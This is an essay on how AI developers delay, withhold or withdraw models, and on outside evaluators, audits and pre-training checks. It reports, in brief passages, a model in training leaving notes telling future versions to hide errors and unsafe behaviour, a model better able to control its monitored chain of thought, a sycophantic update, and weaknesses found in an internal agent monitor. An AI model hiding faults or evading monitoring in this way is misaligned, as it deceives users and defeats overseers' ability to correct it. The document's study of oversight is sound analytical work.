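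OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, in stages in 2019 because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. In February it published a version less than a tenth of the full model's size, followed by larger versions in May and August. It published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay cost OpenAI almost no sales because it had no products at the time. It also did not keep the technology out of circulation for long, since two students announced in August that they had reproduced the full model for about $50,000 of computing.

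OpenAI limited what GPT-6 Astra could do as well as who could use it. On 7 August 2026, it said that it was slowing the release because of what the model might do in cyberattacks, and it voluntarily told the White House, according to Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI never suggested that it might drop the model, and three days later Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company still intended to release it eventually.

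OpenAI released Astra on 3 September without its most advanced cyber abilities, which it reserved for a small group of testers. It had not announced an earlier launch date, so outsiders can't tell how late the model was. OpenAI lost some business with security specialists because of the restriction, but it could still sell Astra for writing, research and ordinary programming.

OpenAI released Astra despite one known problem. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and much harder to jailbreak, but also better at controlling what appeared in its chain of thought, which developers monitor for misbehaviour. OpenAI disclosed the problem, added further monitoring and evidently judged the remaining risk acceptable. Four weeks later, it rejected GPT-6.1 Astra because of that model's faults.

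The two decisions fit several explanations. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap", so it was presumably worth much more to the company than an update a few weeks later. A developer that compared only future gains and losses would therefore accept more risk with GPT-6 Astra. A developer reluctant to waste an expensive training run would do the same. OpenAI may also have simply thought GPT-6.1 Astra was more dangerous.

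### The first Claude

The best evidence against this reluctance dates from the summer of 2022, when Anthropic finished training a chatbot that Amodei described in TIME's *Inside Anthropic* as far more powerful than any he had seen. The company had about 50 employees and no product on sale. Amodei decided to keep testing the model internally instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and TIME estimates that Amodei's decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

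Amodei gave a similar account in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* in 2025. He said Anthropic had delayed the model by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety and didn't want to start a race, and that the delay had "real commercial consequences". Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

This case is a much harder test than GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic resembled the early-stage drug firms with only one candidate, which tended to press ahead. It had already paid for the training, and it gave up the chance to be first with a popular chatbot. If it had followed the drug firms' pattern, its managers would have found a reason to release the model.

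But in the summer of 2022, nobody knew how popular a chatbot would be, so Amodei may have thought he was giving up a modest amount rather than billions. He also told TIME that the choice was "not totally clear-cut". Anthropic benefited too, because many people concerned about AI safety took the decision as proof of its priorities, and that reputation may have helped it recruit staff. The date and the reason both come mainly from Anthropic, which has an interest in the story.

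The case is also hard to generalise from. Training bills were much smaller in 2022, and Anthropic had no public shareholders and no large customers waiting. Its founders had left OpenAI partly over safety and had only recently started the company. They were probably more willing than most managers to accept a commercial loss.

### Delays with another model on sale

Since then, companies that delayed a model have usually had another strong model already on sale. Google released Gemini 3 Deep Think in December 2025 after delays for safety evaluations, according to *AI Roundup 147*. Other Gemini 3 models were available throughout, so Google lost the extra revenue from one product but kept its place in the market.

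In September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed the launch of a model in its Muse family over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He said this while arguing that AI companies could police themselves without an industry-wide slowdown, and the delay supported his case. Without a published test result or an original launch date, outsiders can't tell how serious the problem was or what the delay cost.

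On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic was holding back new models until it got better at detecting and preventing misuse. Scripps News described this as a pause in the general release of new advanced models, but Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says that Anthropic has delayed the release of some frontier models, and Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* says that it postponed only some launches.

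Anthropic's releases that month support the narrower account. It launched Fable 5.2 on 9 November, along with Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) describes them as the company's most powerful models yet. Either the hold began after that launch or it applied only to other models. Dianne Penn, who runs product management for Anthropic's research, told CNBC that the company had asked for "pacing, not pausing".

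Amodei wrote of "costly delays", but the hold probably cost Anthropic little at first because it was selling a flagship model released only three weeks earlier. The hold will cost more as competitors catch up. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and it says the last of them leads a ranking of coding agents. If Anthropic is still withholding its models when a competitor has clearly overtaken it, the hold will be a better test of its priorities.

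The same essay disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. The company's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches points out that the index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy them. The rise therefore doesn't show that investors welcomed the delays, but it does suggest that a developer can announce one without its share price immediately collapsing, at least when it has just released a new model.

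### Taking a model back

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, three days after finishing the rollout. The update made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI lost some of its reputation, but it kept its product and nearly all of its sales by restoring the previous version. This is the best-verified case because millions of people could see the fault themselves.

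After the rollback, OpenAI explained that its standard tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It launched the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision. The favourable trial gave managers a commercial reason to proceed, and they had no measurements to support the testers' warning.

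Sunk cost probably had little influence on OpenAI's decision to release the update, because the update was small and OpenAI could have kept using the old version. The case suggests that a developer may give too little weight to doubts it can't quantify, even when it would lose little by rejecting the update. OpenAI promised to block future launches because of such doubts, even if user trials looked good.

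Qiaeru's *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) reports that the US government also forced a withdrawal, cutting off Fable and Mythos in June 2026, and that Anthropic brought the model back in July with the government involved. Because Anthropic did not make the decision to withdraw, the case is not evidence about the company's own willingness to reject a model.

A developer can't withdraw a model once others have downloaded its trained parameters, so any effective rejection has to come before release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that anyone could download. After its release, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. It later became unavailable from its original source, but copies still circulate widely.

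### Chip shortages, copying and publicity

A developer may have several reasons to withhold a model and mention only the most admirable one. Mythos was large and expensive to run, and Anthropic could barely meet demand for its existing products. According to iPress, Bloomberg's report suggested that Anthropic may have limited the release partly to ration computing power. Another reason was to stop Chinese developers from training their own models on Mythos's answers. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, expected companies to keep their best models from the public because of a mix of computing limits, economics, competition and safety.

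The way Anthropic restricted Mythos gives some support to its own explanation, a concern about cyberattacks. Anthropic chose customers by whether they could help defend important software, whereas a company that was only short of chips could have raised its price or limited how much each customer used. But choosing customers would also have made copying harder, so the restriction isn't evidence for one of those two motives over the other.

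Calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises how powerful it is. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asks whether "most dangerous" has become a new way of saying "most powerful". The US Treasury and the Federal Reserve reportedly warned large banks about Mythos, so Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the risk, although publicizing a real risk can still promote a model.

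Tech Trenches says that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 have repeatedly come close to a launch or a financing event. It notes that Amodei's first essay on slowing AI came ten days before the company released Opus 5.5, and his second came eleven days after its shares began trading. It admits that it can't prove anyone planned the timing.

That pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic launches models so often. It released frontier models on 1 September, 22 September and 9 November. About 71% of the days from September through November fell within two weeks of one of these launches, even without counting smaller models or the share sale. A warning published on a randomly chosen day in that period would probably have fallen close to a launch too.

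A better argument in the same blog is that nobody outside Anthropic can verify when it would otherwise have released a model, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. The objection applies equally to OpenAI's delay of Astra and Meta's delay of Muse. It applies less to GPT-6.1 Astra, because the planned October launch gave outsiders a rough date to compare with.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI has criticised Anthropic's overall direction, citing about $500 billion of computing deals, a team designing chips in secret, the growing use of Claude in the company's own research and quiet changes to its safety commitments (凤凰网, *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路*, 2026). He argued that Anthropic's employees would have seen the same actions as proof of greed if OpenAI had taken them.

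In his post about Mythos, a reply to Calvin, Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. For example, Anthropic's protections against biological misuse are so strict that rivals use them as a selling point against it. He argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only if it stays at the frontier, but conceded that it could have handled some of the criticism better.

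Both men could be right about the facts, because a company can give up several months of sales to make one model safer and still try to build the next one before anybody else. Amodei's list is evidence against the charge that Anthropic never makes sacrifices, but it does little to address Calvin's complaint about where the company is heading. Amodei also estimated the cost of each decision on the list himself.

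### Rejections nobody announces

Public cases are probably a biased sample. A developer that drops a model before announcing it need not tell anyone. It has a reason to disclose the decision when that makes it look responsible, and to stay quiet when the fault would frighten customers or reveal its plans to competitors. Some flagship models may therefore have been abandoned without public knowledge, and the public cases may be more flattering than the rest.

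Anthropic and OpenAI have models they haven't released. In November 2026, Axios reported that both had models far more capable than those they sold, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*. But the companies haven't necessarily rejected these models. Some may still be in training, and others may be waiting for safeguards or a launch date.

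The same sources said that people at the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Business Today's *Stop training new models* describes a middle course, in which companies would offer some of the models' abilities through products for businesses, scientists and mathematicians. Either choice would preserve part of a model's value. An Anthropic mathematician reportedly used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, which is useful publicity even though the model is not for sale.

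Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from misuse by customers, but not from a model that behaves badly during the company's own work. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model secret doesn't make it safe, and that the company would hold one back even at a cost. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Neither company had announced a permanent move to internal use when Axios published its report.

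The public cases also leave out models that developers released despite a warning sign or a missing check. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, which it thought might help amateurs make biological weapons. Two months earlier, it had dropped its promise to define the tests for the next level of danger before such a release. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticised the company for this, and Anthropic replied that it had defined capability thresholds for that level. Opus 4 hadn't failed a test, so the case is better evidence that Anthropic relaxed a promise than that it released an unsafe model.

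DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its V3.2 model in December 2025. The accompanying documents didn't mention safety tests, though DeepSeek may have run some without publishing them. Transformer wrote that the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, but that DeepSeek couldn't withdraw it if that turned out to be wrong. If DeepSeek did no testing, it had no test results to act on, so the release doesn't show whether it would have rejected the model over bad ones.

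Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios they feared that executives would put profits before safety. Employees are among the few people who could know whether managers had released a model over internal objections. But the most worried employees are also the most likely to talk to a reporter, so their accounts can't show how often such releases happen.

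## Outside evaluators and decisions taken before training

A developer's reluctance to reject its own model would matter less if outsiders tested the model or made the decision, or if the developer decided before it had spent the money and had a finished product to give up. Neither approach has been tried for long on frontier models, and the best evidence about outside inspectors comes from factories in India.

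### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure emissions and send the results to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different arrangement on 473 factories.

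The researchers randomly put about half of the factories into the new scheme and left the others to hire auditors as before. In the new scheme, they assigned an auditor to each factory at random. Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly. Independent engineers then returned to a random sample of the factories and repeated some readings, a procedure called back-checking. In the second year, auditors also earned more if the back-checks showed that their readings were accurate.

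Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. A suspiciously large number of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new scheme were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as legal. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at factories in the new scheme, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people.

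The factories in the new scheme also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk from an accurate report because the regulator reserved severe penalties for extreme violations. The power to close a factory belonged to the regulator rather than the auditors, who reported to it.

The researchers changed several things at once, so they can't say exactly how much each contributed. For AI, back-checks would probably be the easiest part to copy. A second team could repeat a random fifth of an evaluator's tests on the same checkpoint, and the evaluator would not know in advance which ones. Every developer could also pay into a central pool, with an independent body choosing who tests which model.

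Randomly assigning evaluators would be harder in AI, because it requires many competent assessors who can replace one another. AI measurements are less clear than smoke readings. For instance, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, so two honest teams could disagree widely. Nobody has accused the main AI evaluators of inventing results, as Gujarat's auditors apparently did. The more likely problem in AI is that an evaluator never sees the evidence that would have changed its conclusion.

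### Shopping for a favourable assessor

A company that sells bonds usually pays a credit rating agency to judge how likely the company is to repay them. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) model this arrangement in *The Credit Ratings Game*. An agency can exaggerate a company's creditworthiness to win its business, but loses future profits if investors catch it. The company sees a proposed rating before deciding whether to buy it, and investors see only the ratings it buys. Some investors take those ratings at face value.

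In this model, competition between agencies can make ratings less informative, because each extra agency gives the company another chance at a good rating. Agencies are also more likely to inflate ratings during a boom, when more investors are trusting and the risk of being caught is lower.

A developer can benefit from shopping around for a favourable assessment even if every assessor is honest. In the earlier example, a test passed 80% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, and a single pass justified about 90% confidence that the model was safe. Suppose the developer privately asks three assessors, whose errors are independent, to run this test and publishes one favourable result. An unsafe model would pass at least once 49% of the time, so a reader who knew that three assessors had been asked should be only about 83% confident that the model is safe.

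Bolton and his co-authors suggest that a company pay for its rating before it knows the result, and that every rating become public. A developer could do the same by naming its assessors before testing begins and letting each publish whatever they find.

Anthropic only partly meets that standard. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators, and those with the least access need its approval to publish. SecureBio has this level of access for its review of the part of Anthropic's August risk report that covers chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic has let SecureBio publish before and says it may give the group more freedom later. But as long as a developer can refuse publication, readers can't tell whether they are seeing all the assessments or only the favourable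 ones.

### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with employee-like access at a developer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised this kind of access in September 2026, and on 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations for a pilot. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes much of the announcement and of Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares OpenAI's four assessments with METR's separate work at Anthropic.

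| Assessor | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, with confidential material removed |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings, with confidential material removed |
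| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Findings, but not results about models used only internally |
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's safety practices | Findings, with narrow categories of material removed |

Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. The assessors can use some of the same material as OpenAI's researchers, such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring records. METR can choose its own priorities within the training run it is studying, but OpenAI acknowledges that this scope is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR proposed.

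Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but it has agreed not to do so just because the information is unfavourable. Apollo's staff use OpenAI's equipment and can have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI approved, though they can propose others.

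None of the four organisations can read OpenAI employees' Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help assessors find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

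Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning about a model. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can also remove evidence from Apollo's reports, and Apollo can explain how much the removal matters. Apollo's main remedy in a dispute is therefore to tell the public that something is missing.

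The assessors' financial ties to OpenAI vary. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) describes Apollo as contracted by OpenAI, which also supplies the computing power for Apollo's and Transluce's tests. Goodfire's position is the most awkward. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Goodfire evidently values its independence, but it would still be better if a potential buyer were not choosing it as an assessor.

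By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about access. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was limiting the evaluation to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the company's initial offer, that Apollo could ask for more, and that the assessors already had access to OpenAI's largest training run, the transcripts and staff. Infobae notes that neither man publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Nightingale expects that Apollo will have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

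Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also criticised the pilot. One, Mikita Balesni, recalled that outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week, although Altman had already promised them employee-like access. The three have an obvious grievance, but they had worked closely with outside evaluators after the attack on Hugging Face. The published terms also support their complaint that the access is narrower than Altman promised.

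None of the four organisations can delay a release. Mowshowitz adds that none has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Transluce may get closest to the release decision, because OpenAI plans a second assessment in early 2027 in which it would share information on how it uses test results to decide on releases.

### METR's two projects at Anthropic

Anthropic went further in October 2026, when it gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data or legally privileged material, and they generally can't see the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the evaluators as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks.

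Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but it can remove passages in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what the passage contained. Anthropic requires that embedded evaluators own none of its shares and don't depend on it financially or operationally. METR also keeps the embedded team's work secret from its other researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

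In a separate project that ran from 12 August to 29 October, METR had already been studying how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR acknowledged that the public had to trust its judgement more than was ideal.

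Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. The argument is reasonable, but it applies most strongly to the most alarming findings, which the public most needs to check. Redactions aren't always this severe. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that it had disclosed nearly everything important to its conclusions.

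The November study also bears on Anthropic's duty to delay highly capable models, which a rough doubling in the speed of AI progress can trigger. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This one researcher's reading had no formal effect, because Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the threshold.

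### Who can stop a release

An assessor that can only report may still change a developer's decision if a bad report costs the developer enough. In the original release example, a model with a 0.10 chance of being unsafe was worth $500 million more to its developer if released than if replaced. A public warning would therefore stop the release only if it cost the developer more than $500 million in lost customers, recruits or goodwill. An authority with the power to block the release could refuse it by applying the public's limit of 0.02.

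The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is close to the weakest end of this scale. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI presented its embedded assessments partly as a way to meet its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord may have helped the assessors gain access to OpenAI, but it gave them no power over a release.

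Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. A legally required audit is stronger than a voluntary one because the company can't cancel it after a disagreement. But auditing a company is different from deciding whether it may sell a model. A yearly audit could also come long after a release, since Anthropic released three frontier models between September and early November 2026.

California's approach is a registry of auditors. A registry can help keep out unqualified firms, but Gujarat's auditors were also professionals, and many reported false readings when the factories paid them. To get the benefit of the Gujarat experiment, a state would also have to decide who picks an auditor from the registry and who pays.

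In June 2026, Dario Amodei called for mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In his essay of 30 November, he proposed that government agencies, or organisations they license, carry out the tests. He also proposed blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

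Amodei considered limiting the computing power that companies can use for AI research, but he preferred blocking individual models because a company could then get permission sooner by making its technology safer. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei suggested Congress could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is warranted. This is still a proposal, but it is the only one of these American arrangements that would let someone outside the company block a release.

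An authority with that power would have its own bias. It would be blamed for approving a model that hurts people, but few people would notice the benefits they lost if it refused a safe one. It may therefore demand too much evidence, especially as the developer pays for the delay. Developers would also have more reason to lobby it or hire its staff. Separating testing from decision-making would help, as in Gujarat, where auditors took the measurements and the regulator set the penalties. Testers would then have less reason to soften a result for fear of the consequences.

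Thezvi quotes Amodei as saying that complying with an AI law should not protect a developer from liability if it fails to take reasonable care. Testers will sometimes miss a fault, and a developer would have less reason to look for faults itself if official approval protected it from liability.

### Deciding before pretraining

An AI developer can investigate a planned model before pretraining, when dropping it costs less, much as a political party can investigate possible candidates before nominating one. In the earlier example of a $400 million training run, dropping the project before training cost the developer $100 million, compared with $500 million for dropping the finished model.

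Before training began, Anthropic decided to postpone its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted time to better secure its model weights (the trained parameters) against theft and to improve the quality of its alignment, according to a passage of Amodei's essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No particular incident prompted the decision. Amodei said Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

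If the model launches a full six weeks late, the delay could still cost about $520 million, at the earlier illustrative figure of $86 million a week. But Anthropic may recover some of the time later, and it had no finished model to give up. The decision is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will accept some delay for safety, but weak evidence of what it would do with a finished model that failed a test.

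OpenAI proposed a more formal check in September 2026, when it called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. Such a rule would put the burden of proof on the developer, which would have to show that it is safe to go on. A safety case could cover how the company will protect the weights, which dangerous abilities it expects to appear, how it will monitor the model and what result would make it stop. Its value depends on who judges it. If the managers who approved the budget also approve the safety case, they will still want the model, although they will have less sunk cost to defend than after training.

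In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers share capability thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI currently define dangerous abilities differently, and both allow themselves some leeway if a rival is careless. With shared thresholds, the same result would count as dangerous at every company, so a developer that held back would have less reason to fear that a rival had chosen a more convenient threshold. But developers could still get different results by testing differently, so shared thresholds would work much better with shared tests or an outside tester.

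### Several smaller decisions

Before training, outside evaluators can examine a developer's security, its monitoring and what happened with its previous model, but they can't yet examine the new model. Many faults appear only during training or afterwards. According to UA.News, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, had begun leaving instructions telling future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Evaluators reviewing the training plan could have asked whether OpenAI would notice such instructions, but they could hardly have predicted them.

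The developer can instead check the model several times and stop as soon as it finds a serious fault. The table uses the same invented project, with $300 million of the $400 million spent on pretraining and the rest on post-training. The last two columns show where the checks find serious faults in two cases, the first with many appearing early and the second with most appearing late.

| When the check happens | Spent so far | Lost by stopping | Faults found, if many show early | Faults found, if most show late |
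|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | $0 | $100 million | 20% | 5% |
| Halfway through pretraining | $150 million | $250 million | 30% | 10% |
| After pretraining | $300 million | $400 million | 30% | 15% |
| Finished model | $400 million | $500 million | 20% | 70% |

The loss from stopping grows as training proceeds because the developer needs to spend less to finish a model worth $500 million. If it checks only the finished model, it loses $500 million each time it rejects one. With four checks, the average loss falls to $315 million if many faults show up early, but only to $440 million if most show up late.

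The effect on whether the developer stops could be larger. Suppose it has promised to stop after finding a serious fault, and breaking the promise would cost it $300 million in lost trust. It would keep the promise only at the first two checks, where stopping costs less than that. It would therefore never stop a faulty project if the only check came at the end, but with four checks it would stop half of them if faults show up early, or 15% if they show up late. Managers who also wanted to justify past spending would feel no pressure to do so before pretraining and the most at the end.

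Early checks help, but they can't replace a credible decision about the finished model. They might make that decision harder if managers treat each pass as a promise that the model will go on sale. A developer could reduce this risk by stating in advance that passing one check only allows a project to continue to the next. More checks also mean more false alarms, and a developer that stops a safe project because of one loses money without protecting anybody.

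### Whether assessors can stay independent

METR doesn't take money from the developers it evaluates, but its evaluations and research depend on access to models and tokens (units of model use), which AI companies have given it, according to METR's *Featured Research*. A company that disliked METR's conclusions could stop giving it access. METR knew early on how weak this position was. Its post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explained that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was not an audit, that it had no right to publish its findings and that nobody formally expected them to affect deployment.

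METR has since shown that it will criticise a company that gives it access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access, so this criticism didn't end the relationship. One case can't show that every developer would react this way, or that evaluators never soften their language. A law that guaranteed access would protect evaluators better than a company's goodwill.

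Donations can't remove every conflict of interest, but they can make an evaluator harder to pressure. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, roughly what Anthropic earned in nine hours during the third quarter. Developers could easily afford a central pool that paid for many more evaluators, and no developer would then be paying its own assessor.

### Leaks and a shortage of people

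Every outsider with access to a model's secrets could lose or steal them. The danger is greater if the same organisation works for several competitors, as METR does. In two security incidents earlier in 2026, attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's public computer systems, though METR believes they didn't reach any sensitive information.

Developers can reduce the risk of assessors leaking information by making them work on company equipment, as OpenAI does, or by keeping some technical details from them. Companies already accept a similar risk when they hire employees. These precautions work best when they are narrow. A model's exact design would be very useful to a rival, but a report that managers overruled a safety warning would mostly embarrass the developer. A developer that treats both as confidential is protecting itself from criticism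 as well as from theft.

There may also be too few qualified evaluators. METR's team has six people, or one for almost 900 Anthropic employees. Jacob Krell, of the cybersecurity firm Suzu Labs, argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people could not audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time trying to keep up with its documents. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell pointed out that banks get whole teams of examiners and have decades of experience with them.

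A team of six probably can't check everything, but a small team can still find important faults. In October 2026, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, reported finding several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents after attacking it for three weeks. Small teams should concentrate on a few questions and say clearly what they didn't examine, since readers could otherwise mistake silence for approval.

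Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to expand this kind of work, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. That could ease the shortage by training many more evaluators. But Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI and may not want to alarm those customers, so the partnership could bring back the conflict of interest that Gujarat's central pool was meant to remove.

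### Start dates and smaller rivals

A developer can announce that it has delayed pretraining without giving outsiders any way to check. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the weeks of the delay on post-training anyway, in which case the delay would have slowed its work very little. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That is plausible, but it still gives the public no date to check.

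An embedded evaluator could do better. METR saw data on Anthropic's computing during its study of research speed, and with similar access it could check whether the company had started a large training run in December. It would need an agreed definition of pretraining, because a developer could call the first weeks of a run an experiment or continue training an existing base model. It would also need to see the original schedule before the company announced the delay, so that it could measure the delay from the planned start date.

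Finally, these rules could help the largest companies. If assessments and safety cases cost $20 million a year, that would be about 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue in one quarter, but 14% of what MiniMax spent on research computing in the year before it went public. A power to block training could also favour a company that has already trained a strong model, because its rivals would need permission to catch up. Amodei runs such a company, and his proposal would benefit it if regulators mainly blocked its rivals.

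Lawmakers could limit this advantage by applying the rules only to models above a capability threshold and by charging developers for assessments in proportion to their revenue. They could also apply the same safety conditions to models a company has already trained and is using internally. Otherwise the leading developer could keep using its strongest model for research while its competitors waited for permission to build their own.
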